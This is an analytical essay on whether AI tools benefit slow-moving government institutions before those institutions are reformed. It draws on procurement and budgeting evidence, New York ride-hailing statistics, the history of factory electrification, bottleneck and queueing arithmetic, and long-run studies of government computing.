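# Whether AI Benefits Slow-Moving Institutions Before They Are Reformed: Evidence from Procurement, Defence, Health and Infrastructure

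## What it means for benefits to arrive before reform

Government departments, armed forces and public health systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) for many separate jobs, such as flagging suspicious tax returns, reading medical scans and checking building permits. Some of these uses have brought benefits quickly. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used an AI system to cut the number of buildings people had to review from over a million to 77,000, according to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*.

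Some people expect AI to reach slow public institutions first through narrow uses, which then force the institutions to change how they budget, hire, buy and decide. Others think reform has to come first. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, argues that AI brings meaningful change only alongside effective operating models, and that without them it may amplify existing inefficiencies. Judging between these views requires some idea of why the institutions are slow.

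### Why public institutions move slowly

Government funding is short-term and inflexible. UK spending reviews typically look one to three years ahead, and the UK government's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) cites a senior leader in the National Health Service (NHS) who said that every year brings at least one round of reprioritisation, in which repairs to old systems lose out. Budget rules also separate capital (things an office buys and owns) from day-to-day spending. Software used to be mostly capital but now comes mostly by subscription, which counts as day-to-day spending. Yet less than half of the new digital spending examined in the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews was day-to-day money, against a public-sector benchmark of 78%. An office can therefore have money for a server it doesn't need but not for the software subscription it needs. Departments must also state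 full costs and requirements before they start, which is hard for an AI project with few precedents.

Many people then have to agree, as Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal programme in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book, identifies their main diagnosis as "the complexity of joint action", meaning that a project needs approvals from many participants and those agreements have to last. Pressman and Wildavsky drew an analogy with probability. If a project needs *n* independent approvals and each has probability *p*, the chance of getting them all is *p* to the power *n*. With thirty approvals at 95% each, the chance is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the project would usually fail even though hardly anyone opposed it.

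That arithmetic is too pessimistic because it assumes a project can ask each office only once. If each office will consider a second request, again with a 95% chance of approval, the chance per approval rises to 99.75% and the chance of getting all thirty to about 93%. Officials can also bundle approvals, or first persuade a respected office whose consent will sway others. A project can therefore survive a long list of sign-offs, but every repeat request slows it down. Even small purchases can face long lists. The UK reviewers found a process that sent a £90 software licence to a department's digital and technology assurance board.

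Public bodies also owe people fairness in a way that most companies don't, and generally have to treat like cases alike, give reasons and hear appeals. The OECD found that procurement officials are often unsure whether they may use AI, and fear that a losing bidder will challenge the result. In many countries the rules don't mention AI, and a cautious official takes that to mean it isn't allowed. Even a flexible law can become a rigid rule as it passes down a hierarchy, which Jennifer Pahlka calls the "cascade of rigidity" in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024).

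The official's caution makes sense given how voters behave. *Democracy and Government Performance* (Boyne, James and colleagues, 2009) compared the quality of English councils' services from 2001 to 2007 with the vote share of the parties running them, and found no steady relationship. Across 276 observations from 134 councils, one more point on a 100-point service score went with a change of 0.018 percentage points in the vote, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters punished poor performance but rewarded excellent councils no more than mediocre ones. The study covers politicians and whole councils rather than officials and software, but the UK reviewers reported something similar inside the civil service, where leaders get little reward in pay or promotion for digitising a service. Managers who try a new tool also carry most of the risk.

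Not all of this is waste. Writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, argue that much of a bureaucracy's work is striking bargains between goals that have no common measure. The War Production Board, for example, had to weigh the needs of the US war effort against those of civilians. Officials at every level adjust to one another as they work, in addition to following orders from the top. On this view, some of the delay comes from the bargaining itself, so a faster tool won't remove it.

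Weak technology is now a less likely explanation for the slowness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the evaluation group METR and found fast gains in abilities that matter for AI research. METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to finish it. On its original measure, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff had models design tests for them and found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that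 none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

Two other facts suggest that capability is not the main limit. First, Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) describes the US federal government as falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, although both have much the same technology to choose from. Second, the OECD found that many government projects remain at an early stage even though governments still lean towards older, well-understood methods. If immature technology were the problem, stalled pilots should mostly involve the newest models. In a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI, 58% were still in planning, pilot or development.

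### Central reform, edge use and two separate claims

Central reform is a change to an institution's general rules, made by those with authority over the whole institution. It may cover law, budgeting, hiring, purchasing or lines of authority. The *Performance Review of Digital Spend* by HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, proposes one such reform, a new approach to funding digital work across government. If ministers adopt it, the rules will change for every department at once.

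Edge use means using AI for one task or in one unit without first changing the institution's general rules. A clear example is a hospital that uses its existing budget to buy an AI tool for reading medical scans.

The argument that AI will come in through the edges contains two claims. The timing claim is that edge uses bring measurable benefits before central reform happens. The causal claim is that edge uses, or rivals outside the institution, cause central reform. The policy writer Samuel Hammond places his hopes largely in the rivals. The timing claim can be true even if the causal claim is false, though people often conflate them. A hospital might use AI to read scans faster for twenty years under unchanged rules. A successful edge use could even make reform less likely by relieving the pressure to change the rules.

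The main objection to the timing claim is that technology rarely produces benefits by itself. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), a synthesis without new data, draws on work by Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, who hold that the benefits of AI in public administration depend on changes in routines, structure, governance and culture. The changes in work, skills and authority that a technology needs before it produces benefits are usually called complementary changes. The objection is serious but not decisive, because a complementary change need not be a central reform. The timing claim survives if a radiology department can rearrange its own shifts around a scan reader, but fails for that case if the new shifts need a different national pay scale. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has the authority to make the changes that the tool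 requires.

### Four things that can happen to an edge use

Suppose an edge use has begun. What happens next falls roughly into four types, and the examples here are invented.

A benefit that arrives before reform may lead to reform. For example, a district hospital might use AI to read scans at night, even though the national payment schedule covers only scans read by a doctor and the hospital loses money on each scan the AI reads. If the hospital publishes its results and other hospitals complain about the schedule, the health ministry may rewrite it for everyone.

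A more comfortable outcome is absorption, in which the institution adopts the tool but keeps its rules and distribution of power. For example, a city planning office might get a permit checker that finds mistakes in a minute. Applicants would have fewer forms sent back, but the same four officials would still sign each permit in the same order.

In a bypass, people get the service outside the institution, which doesn't change. For example, a public skin clinic tries an app that sorts photographs of moles, then restricts it to the few patients its referral rules allow. Everyone else faces a ten-week wait, and many pay the app's maker directly to use it.

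The institution may also withdraw the tool. For example, an army depot might test software that predicts which spare parts its trucks will need, then go back to its spreadsheet when the pilot money runs out because it has no budget line for the subscription.

The planning office supports the timing claim but not the causal one. The depot might have saved some money before March, so a benefit can be real without lasting. These outcomes can also change. The payment schedule might take eight years to change, and a researcher who visited the hospital in its second year would have classified it as absorption.

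### Cases that strain the definition

Procurement causes the most confusion, because purchasing is itself one of the central controls. When a clinic buys an AI tool under existing purchasing rules, that is an edge use. So is a purchasing office's use of a model to draft tenders, as long as the rules for choosing a winner stay the same. A government carries out a central reform, even if a small one, when it rewrites the purchasing rules so that all its agencies can buy AI more easily or let software score bids. Purchases of AI therefore need to be assessed separately from the use of AI in purchasing, and a rise in AI spending does not show whether purchasing has improved.

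A tool that headquarters issues to everybody is harder to classify. Australia began a closed trial of GovAI, a government AI tool, in May 2025 and opened access to all employees of its public service in August. GovAI isn't an edge use, because it isn't confined to one task or unit. It isn't central reform either, if budgets, hiring and lines of authority stay as they were. Any gains from it would show that benefits can come without reform, but not that they start at the edge. The US Defense Department may be a step closer to reform. Knight First Amendment Institute writers note that a senior department official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Lines of authority stay the same while the check is only advice, but they would change if officers needed the software's approval before acting.

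Exemptions are also hard to classify. If a minister lets one drone unit skip the normal purchasing steps, the general rule still stands, so this is not central reform. But someone at the top had to act before the benefit could arrive, so the case is only weak evidence that benefits come before reform.

Whether a rule is central or local also depends on which institution is meant. In the English health service, each of 209 hospital and other secondary care bodies negotiates and buys its own computing infrastructure, so a rule that covers a whole hospital is central to that hospital but local to the NHS. Where power is this scattered, there may be no single set of rules whose reform would count as reform of the whole institution.

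### What would count for and against each claim

The best evidence that benefits can arrive before reform would be a measured improvement in something the public cares about, compared with similar places that lacked the tool, while the general rules stayed the same. Faster paperwork is not quite enough. In Peru, an AI system cut the time needed to draft protection measures for victims of domestic violence from three hours to 40 seconds, according to the OECD. That is a large gain for the court, but whether victims get protection sooner also depends on the other steps in the process. Evidence against the claim would be tools that achieve nothing until a rule changes, or gains that disappear once a pilot's extra staff and money are gone. Measurements are often missing, with only 8% of UK government AI projects showing measurable benefits, but their absence is not evidence either way.

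Trials are a good way to test this claim, especially if they assign the tool at random. Statistical studies can help where nobody ran a trial. Many use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in an unexposed group. Before-and-after reports are weaker because they have no comparison group, so other changes in the same months can be mistaken for the tool's effect.

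The causal claim also requires the edge use to come before the reform, and there should be some trace of influence, such as minutes or testimony in which the people who changed the rules cite the tool. Ideally, similar institutions without the tool would have left their rules alone. It would count against the claim if reform came just as often where nobody used the tool, if a war, scandal or budget crisis explained it better, or if tools were used for decades and the rules never changed. The Treasury's funding review shows how easily AI could be given credit wrongly. New funding rules would help AI projects and would come after many edge uses of AI, but subscription software had strained the old budget rules for years and could explain the change on its own.

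We can learn almost nothing about any of this from a six-month trial. Long-run studies of earlier government computing are more useful because they cover enough years for rules to change, though they concern older machines. Case studies and military histories can follow a decision from person to person, but they cover few cases, which writers may have picked because they were dramatic. Laws and court judgments show which obstacles are binding and which are only habit. Spending records and inventories of AI uses show where the tools are, but an inventory entry doesn't show whether a tool helped anyone or led to a rule change. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on inventories, jobs data and interviews to conclude that US federal adoption has sped up but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

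## The argument that outside adoption forces institutions to change

People who expect outside adoption of AI to change slow institutions rarely set out the whole argument. It has four premises, and each faces an objection.

1. AI is useful for single tasks without central permission. Lewis notes that suppliers now build generative AI (software that writes text, code or images) into office products that US agencies may already use, so a caseworker can summarise a file today. The objection is that tools need more permission as they do more. An AI agent that changes records or sends letters needs access to those systems, and in the US federal government that brings in security law and the agency's chief information officer.
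2. Visible success, competition or overload then puts pressure on the people who set the general rules. But success can also relieve pressure, and so can competition. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to lorries.
3. Those people respond by reforming the rules. They have other options, though. They can ban the tool, exempt it, ration the service or hire more staff to cope.
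4. All this takes less time than reforming first. Against that, early choices can make later reform harder. Lewis writes that many agencies tied themselves to a single supplier when they first moved to cloud computing, and that this still limits what they can change.

The timing claim depends only on the first premise and a measurable benefit, while the causal claim depends on the first three premises. The fourth premise matters most to a minister deciding where to begin, but it is the hardest to test because no one can observe the same institution taking both routes.

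### Hammond's version

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, develops much of this argument in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, striking a bargain and checking that they keep it. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist. If outside contractors are hard to monitor, a company may do better to hire employees.

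Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. People who live near a polluting factory could in principle negotiate with its owner, but there are so many of them that a tax on pollution is easier to arrange. If AI makes bargaining and monitoring much easier, governments may no longer be needed for some of the jobs they do now.

There is some historical evidence that technology can change the shape of a state in this way. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the economists could compare connected places with unconnected ones. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials, and Hammond accepts that AI could have the same effect. Hammond still expects liberal governments to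 weaken relative to the rest of society, because constitutional rights stop them from using the most intrusive tools and private companies adopt AI much faster.

The pressure in these essays comes largely from overload. In a scenario for 2032 to 2035, Hammond imagines agencies suffering the equivalent of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops responding. AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, and AI tax accountants make everyone's affairs so complicated that the tax authority can audit hardly anybody. Hammond discussed such attacks on courts and regulators again in a 2026 interview with Forethought.

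This is a forecast rather than evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. AI makes it easier to write a fifty-page objection, while the official who receives it may still have a legal duty to read and answer it. It is much less clear that overload leads to reform. In Hammond's own scenario, the courts cope by rationing their capacity, sorting disputes by type, and more and more civil and commercial cases bypass them by moving to private arbitration.

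Hammond doesn't expect the pressure to fix the US government. By default, he expects slower governments to "either fragment or recede to a few core competencies" while private companies take over the rest. High-trust countries with ministerial systems would carry out sweeping civil service reforms, but similar American efforts would get stuck in the Senate, the courts, purchasing problems and union protests, and the reforms Congress passed wouldn't be radical enough. By the late 2030s, the federal government would have handed many of its administrative functions to contractors.

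That is mostly bypass, and it leaves behind a hollowed-out state. Hammond's remedy is central reform. *Ninety-five theses on AI* (Hammond, 2024) calls for "firmware-level" changes to the civil service, purchasing, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) names the danger the "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. It also warns of the opposite, a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI for surveillance and control. Hammond's essays therefore support the claim that outside adoption puts pressure on institutions, but they give much less support to the claim that the institutions will respond by reforming.

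### Ride-hailing in New York

Hammond's main real-world example is ride-hailing. Before Uber and Lyft, cities regulated their own taxis, usually through licences. The apps let riders and drivers find each other directly, and customer ratings partly replaced licensing. Hammond calls the result a "microcosmic regime change", and writes that in New York the taxi share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years.

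City records support the claimed direction of change but not its speed. The table gives average trips per day. Figures up to 2018 come from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018). The 2024 figures combine the commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024* with its commissioner's testimony, which appears in citymeetings.nyc's *TLC industry overview and trip statistics* (2025).

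| Period | Taxis | Uber, Lyft and other large apps | Other hired cars | Taxi share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 404,000 | 254,000 | 108,000 | 53% |
| 2017 | 343,000 | 435,000 | 91,000 | 39% |
| January to June 2018 | 322,000 | 601,000 | 80,000 | 32% |
| 2024 (yellow taxis only) | 112,000 | 653,000 | 54,000 | 14% |

The 2024 share is close to Hammond's 10%, but the starting figure of 90% is harder to defend. Hired-car companies began sending the city full trip records only in April 2015, and the Uber figures in Schneider (2016), *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City*, also begin that year, so nobody can calculate the earlier share exactly. Still, 90% looks too high. Excluding app trips, taxis made only 79% of trips in 2016, because New Yorkers already used a lot of pre-booked cars. Hammond's figure can be right only if it leaves those cars out.

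Five years also looks too short. The apps had 74% of for-hire trips by 2019, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*, so taxis had at most 26% eight years after Uber arrived. The pandemic followed, and the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission found that taxi trips in 2021 were 64% below their 2019 level, so competition from the apps doesn't explain the whole decline.

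A falling share can also exaggerate what the taxis lost. Schneider found that between January 2015 and January 2016, yellow taxis lost 60,000 trips a day, nearly as many as the 70,000 Uber gained. But from 2016 to early 2018, the apps gained 347,000 trips a day, while taxis and other hired cars together lost 110,000. About two-thirds of the apps' growth must have come from elsewhere, such as the subway or trips people wouldn't otherwise have made.

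New York's commission kept a good deal of control over the market, which counts against Hammond's larger claim that control moved from a public commission to private platforms. A 2018 city law let the commission limit the number of hired cars, and since 2019 it has set minimum pay for drivers on the big apps. When the companies got around the pay rules by locking drivers out of the apps, the commission wrote new rules against lockouts. It approved twelve packages of rules in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026), it again decided not to open up ordinary licences for hired cars.

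This is fairly good evidence that outside adoption forces institutions to change. Uber started operating in New York in 2011, and seven years later the city changed its general rules, largely because of Uber. But the older taxi system hardly changed. New York had 13,587 yellow taxi licences in 2016 and 13,589 at the end of 2025, and only licensed taxis may pick up people who hail a car in the street. The two systems have also begun to merge. In one recent month, Uber passed more than 800,000 ride requests in Manhattan on to taxis.

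The change was also expensive for many taxi owners, who had borrowed heavily to buy their licences. By the end of 2024 a city programme had arranged $473 million in debt forgiveness for 2,042 of them.

### How other governments responded to Uber

New York was stricter than most American cities. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) studied how US cities, state legislatures and courts dealt with Uber. They found that Uber generally began by ignoring the existing taxi rules, and that politicians then wrote separate rules for Uber and left the taxi rules in place.

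Uber largely got what it wanted from the new rules, an outcome the study calls "challenger capture". The company often mobilised large numbers of customers and drivers to lobby for it, but they had no independent power, so they got their way mainly when their interests matched the company's. Drivers gained less, and lawyers took their complaints to court but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

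Texas, Florida and Ohio went further and passed laws that rule out any local control of ride-hailing, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law. These laws are central reforms because a higher authority changed the general rules for everyone. They also show that outside pressure can produce a different reform from the one its supporters wanted. For example, a city council that hoped to modernise its taxi rules could lose any say over ride-hailing.

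Countries responded quite differently to Uber, as *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) shows by comparing the United States, Germany and Sweden. American governments mostly adapted their rules to let Uber operate. Germany defended its existing rules and all but shut the company down. Sweden eventually barred UberPop, the cheap service that used drivers without commercial licences, but changed its taxi rules so that Uber could carry on with another service.

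Thelen attributes the difference to who organised and how quickly. Earlier levels of regulation can't explain it, because both Germany and the United States had heavily regulated taxis. In the United States the fight took place city by city. Uber had time to win loyal customers, and it could present the dispute as consumer choice against a taxi monopoly. In Germany the national taxi association acted almost at once and took the dispute to regulators and courts, where the main issue was that Uber was breaking the law. Few Germans depended on the service by then, so few objected when it was withdrawn. In Sweden the argument was mainly about tax, and taxi firms, unions and the tax authorities took the same side.

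Thelen chose three countries with different outcomes, so the comparison can't show how often outside pressure leads to reform. It does show that the third premise can fail even when the technology, company and sales pitch are the same. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, expect AI to have similarly uneven effects. They borrow an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's workforce, wages rose. Lords in the east used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there, while feudalism weakened in the west.

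The ride-hailing example is also only partly applicable to hospitals and planning offices. The taxi commission licensed a service that private drivers sold, so a rival could ignore the rules and still collect fares. Companies can sell some of what a health service provides, such as an opinion on a photograph of a mole, but many public bodies provide something nobody else can, such as a building permit. Outside competition is therefore more likely to put pressure on health services and schools than on offices that issue permits or decide who gets benefits. For those offices, the pressure has to come from overload or from the example of a neighbouring office that does better.

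### Why a tool may need other changes first

The rival view is that large benefits come only after complementary changes. Its best-known example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, and factories often had several floors to keep the shafts short. When electric motors arrived, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with one big motor, which saved some fuel but changed little about the work. The larger gains came when engineers put a small motor on each machine. Owners could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

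Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s. David argued that much of the delay was sensible, because switching sooner would have meant scrapping factories that still worked.

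This history doesn't quite show that reform must come first, though people often cite it as proof. Owners who only swapped engines still got a small benefit, and an owner could rebuild one factory without any central reform. The comparison is discouraging for public offices mainly because the person who runs one often can't rearrange it. Better new factories could also replace old ones, which seldom happens with government ministries.

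When a firm adopts a major new technology, it spends time and money on training, redesigning work and cleaning up data. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, points out that official statistics mostly don't count these investments as output. Suppose an office of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign how it handles cases. It now closes about 10% fewer cases with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls. If the redesign works, productivity later rises above where it started, which gives the curve its J shape. The paper estimates that counting such hidden investments in computer hardware and software would put US productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level.

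An early evaluation of an AI tool might therefore find no gain, or even a loss, in an office that will later gain a great deal. A tool that doesn't work produces the same early result. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the office has invested in retraining staff or redesigning its work. If it has done neither, there is no reason to expect results to improve.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and adoption. Inventions can come quickly, they argue, but adoption happens only as fast as people and organisations can change, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

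Hammond's essays contain a reply. Earlier software needed a custom project to fit it into each office. Large language models fit existing processes more easily because they can work with ordinary documents and instructions. Hammond expects later systems to learn a job by watching an employee do it, which would remove most of the difficulty of installing them.

The two sides probably disagree most about whether an institution must change before it can benefit from AI. An office doesn't have to reorganise to take on a new employee, and it wouldn't have to for an AI that could take an employee's place. But an office that gains a very fast employee and changes nothing else still has the same forms, approvals and queues.

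Lewis's position is somewhere between the two. Lewis argues that structural reform must accompany AI, and that savings at the edge may never spread because US budget rules often stop agencies from keeping what they save and reward them for spending everything they have. When cloud computing became cheaper, government rarely saved any money. Yet Lewis also recommends starting with small, low-risk pilots, and one of the examples would bring a benefit before reform. An AI assistant could help disaster victims apply to several agencies at once, reusing their information, tracking their applications and pointing out missing documents before the agencies had modernised all their own systems.

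### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

The US government keeps paper retirement records underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Lewis points out that an AI tool could extract data from scanned files very quickly, but that overall processing time would barely improve if staff still had to fetch and handle the paper.

A simple calculation shows how much a faster step is worth. Suppose an approval takes 100 days, of which drafting takes 20, and AI makes the drafting ten times faster. Drafting now takes two days. The other 80 days haven't changed, so the approval takes 82 days. In general, if the whole process takes *T* days, one step takes *a* days and AI makes that step *s* times faster, then:

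new time = (*T* − *a*) + *a*/*s*

As *s* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the new time can never fall below *T* − *a*. Even instant drafting would leave this approval at 80 days. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

An 18% cut in waiting time is worth having, and it may be enough to support the timing claim. But a minister who sees only the demonstration of the drafting tool may expect something much closer to a tenfold improvement.

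The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that none is removed, and that the wait at every other step stays the same. These assumptions can overstate the tool's benefit. If the 20 days of drafting happen during a 60-day environmental survey, faster drafting saves no time overall.

The formula underestimates the benefit when AI makes a whole step unnecessary. Suppose 30 of the remaining 80 days go to a second office that checks drafts for errors, and the AI's drafts are so reliable that the check no longer finds any. Dropping the check would cut the approval from 82 days to 52, which saves more time than any improvement in drafting speed could. If a local manager has the authority to drop it, the office gets this large benefit without central reform, but if a law requires the check, the 30 days remain until the law changes.

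Queues can make the formula wrong in either direction. Take an office where one official can handle an average of ten files a week and nine arrive. If files arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time a file spends in the office:

average time in weeks = 1/(files the official can handle per week − files that arrive per week)

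If an official can handle 10 files a week and 9 arrive on average, the average file takes 1/(10 − 9), or one week, to get through, and spends most of that time waiting. If AI doubles the official's capacity to 20 files a week, the average time falls to 1/(20 − 9), or one-eleventh of a week.

An improvement elsewhere can also lengthen the same queue. Suppose AI helps applicants rather than the official, and the number of files rises from 9 to 9.5 a week. The average time doubles to two weeks. At ten files a week or more, the backlog grows without limit. This is Hammond's overloaded agency on a small scale, and a modest rise in applications is enough to cause it when the office is already close to capacity. The office could respond by giving the official an AI tool too, by charging a fee or by refusing incomplete applications. Depending on its rules, it may need permission from above to do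 any of these.

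## What long-run studies of government computing found

The people who can give that permission usually also decide which computers an office gets, and they have their own interests. Kenneth Kraemer, John King, James Danziger, William Dutton and Rob Kling studied how such people used computers in American government, in a research programme based mainly at the University of California, Irvine. The programme ran from the mainframe era into the web era, long enough for computers to have changed the rules if they were going to.

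### The study of 42 cities

Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, asked who gained influence over decisions when a city used computers. They used 1976 data from 42 US cities with more than 50,000 people. All 42 already had computers, and Kraemer and Dutton chose them to differ in how advanced their systems were, how widely they used them and how they organised the work.

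Officials filled in questionnaires, and six investigators visited the cities for an average of three person-weeks each. The investigators wrote a history of computing in each city, then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official.

Kraemer and Dutton tested five predictions about who would gain from computing in city government. Some scholars expected professional managers to gain, because computers would help them monitor their subordinates. Others expected the gains to go to technical experts, meaning planners who could analyse data. A third group favoured elected politicians, who could use data to win support. Pluralists expected all these groups to benefit. The fifth prediction, called reinforcement, was that computing strengthens whoever already runs the city.

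Computing changed at least one official's influence in about 80% of the cities, though usually not by much. Planners and managers each gained in about 27% of cities, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. City councils gained in 5% and lost in 20%. Almost everybody gained somewhere, which seems to fit the pluralists' view, but one official's gain in a city did not tend to go with gains for the others, as it should have if the groups were sharing the benefits.

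The way a city was already run was a better predictor of who gained influence from much the same technology. Influence tended to move to the manager in council-manager cities, where an elected council hires a professional to run the departments, and to the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor. In larger cities, where departments had more independence, it moved away from the top manager and towards the planners and departments.

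The evidence for this is only suggestive. The investigators saw each city at one point in time and had to reconstruct earlier changes from interviews and records. They also knew which cities had strong mayors when they rated who had gained, so their expectations may have affected the ratings. And 27% of 42 cities is only about eleven, a small number to divide by type of government. But Kraemer and Dutton cite a similar finding by Hoffman, who studied the Soviet Union and concluded that computers were helping Communist Party leaders pursue their traditional goals.

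The study also suggests that reform can shape technology. Earlier reformers had given many American cities professional managers and planners. Kraemer and Dutton thought these officials had since become powerful enough to use computing to their own advantage, which would mean the reform came first.

### Four propositions about computers and reform

More than two decades later, Kraemer and King's *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2003) reviewed the research by their group and others. They called the view that information technology causes administrative reform the "reform hypothesis" and divided it into four propositions. The paper began as a conference talk and came out in a journal in 2006.

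The broadest proposition is that computers can reform public administration and its relations with the outside world. Kraemer and King's main evidence against it is the failure of information-and-referral systems in the 1970s. Many separate public and private agencies provided social services in large American cities. The US Department of Health, Education and Welfare and many state and local governments hoped shared computer systems would let these agencies pool information about clients, needs and resources. Supporters also hoped the systems would lead to joint administration and central budgeting, which earlier reforms had not achieved.

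The local agencies didn't see what they would gain, and the systems could not make them cooperate. Despite huge investments, both the systems and the wider reform effort ended. This is an uncomfortable precedent for the causal claim about AI, because the supporters had hoped that a useful tool would lead organisations to reorganise around it.

Central budgeting and accounting went better. Financial systems often forced reluctant finance directors and department heads to reveal old practices that fell below professional standards. Kraemer and King allow that centralised accounting might have failed without computers as governments grew and spread out. But reformers had wanted more professional financial management since the early twentieth century, so computers helped with a change people already expected. Kraemer and King conclude that technology can help with reform in such cases but doesn't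 cause it.

Their own example allows a slightly stronger causal claim than that. If central accounting would have failed without computers, computers were one of its causes, even though they didn't start the reform. AI might similarly help where officials have agreed on a new rule but can't administer it by hand.

The next proposition is that computers change the structure of organisations. Kraemer and King found that decentralised governments had decentralised their mainframes before small computers arrived, and that core government work then used small computers mainly to give staff access to the central machines. Many people had expected mainframes to centralise power and small computers to spread it.

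Who controlled computing mattered more than the type of machine. Middle managers who controlled it tended to use it to increase their own numbers, while top managers who controlled it tended to use it to cut middle managers. Kraemer, Dedrick and King (1995), in *The Impact of Information Technology on City Government in the United States*, add that such cuts usually needed an outside shock, such as a large loss of revenue.

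A third proposition is that computing, properly used, benefits administrators, staff and citizens. Kraemer and King accept that computing brought benefits, mainly in repetitive work such as sending bills, recording payments and paying employees. Governments got these benefits while keeping their existing structures, which is good evidence that institutions can benefit before they are reformed. But the benefits went mostly to functions that the dominant political and administrative groups favoured. The systems did not serve the particular needs of poor, homeless, elderly or disabled people.

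Kraemer and King reject the fourth proposition, that managers don't understand what computers can do or won't try. Supporters of the reform hypothesis often reply with this claim. But governments with professional administrators were more likely to adopt computers, and their managers pushed hard for systems that served their own interests.

### Why managers seldom reform themselves

Kraemer and King think the reform hypothesis wrongly assumes that the people at the top want their organisations to change. Managers buy computer systems to get better information, control resources, justify their decisions and look professional. These aims may also be good for the public, but they rarely require a manager to give up power. For example, a budgeting system can show department heads exactly how much they have left to spend, and also let the executives above them cancel the funding for every vacant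 post at once.

Managers may also have good reasons to keep the existing structure. Kraemer and King point out that bureaucracies have had decades to learn how to do complicated work reliably, and that the reform hypothesis includes no account of what is wrong with them. When a government does need reform, they think new laws and court decisions are far more powerful than computers.

If this account is right, institutions will absorb most edge uses of AI into their existing procedures. For example, a planning director who buys a permit checker will probably choose one that fits the director's own approval process.

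One weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any result. In the late 1980s Santa Monica, California, set up a public network that let residents message the city government and discuss local issues from home or from public terminals. Kraemer and King count this as reinforcement, even though it appears to have helped ordinary citizens, because the city was already liberal and its leaders valued participation. On that reasoning, a system counts as reinforcement whether it helps managers or citizens, since helping citizens reinforces a culture that already favours them.

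A clearer counterexample would be a system that gave influence to people who had little before. Kraemer and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Judith Innes that found something close to this in environmental impact assessments and community development grants. Officials seldom based decisions directly on the data they collected, but its availability helped new people raise issues and influence plans. Kraemer and colleagues admit that this calls their earlier conclusions into question. Still, agencies had collected the data because a rule required it, so the rule had made the newcomers' influence possible.

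### The internet, AI and outside rivals

The internet was a harder test of the theory because it connected agencies directly to the public. Jane Fountain, the political scientist who wrote *Building the Virtual State* (2001), initially expected it to overwhelm resistance and change organisations rapidly. After studying US federal agencies, Fountain concluded that even the most innovative projects usually worked at the surface of an agency's operations. In a passage that Kraemer and King quote, Fountain writes that agencies accept such projects because the projects "leave the deep structure of political relationships intact".

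A passport office, for instance, can put its application form online without changing who may approve a passport. But Kraemer and King also quote Fountain calling technology a catalyst for social, economic and political change, which they present as the view they oppose.

Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it dates from the 1960s to the 1980s. Kraemer and King accept that other countries may have differed, but argue that the United States should have been an easy place to find computer-led reform because its governments spent heavily on computers and had a long tradition of administrative reform. They say the older studies still apply because they examined how governments used computers rather than particular machines. But they complain that systematic research on the effects of government computing almost disappeared after the 1980s, so there is least evidence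 for the years closest to AI.

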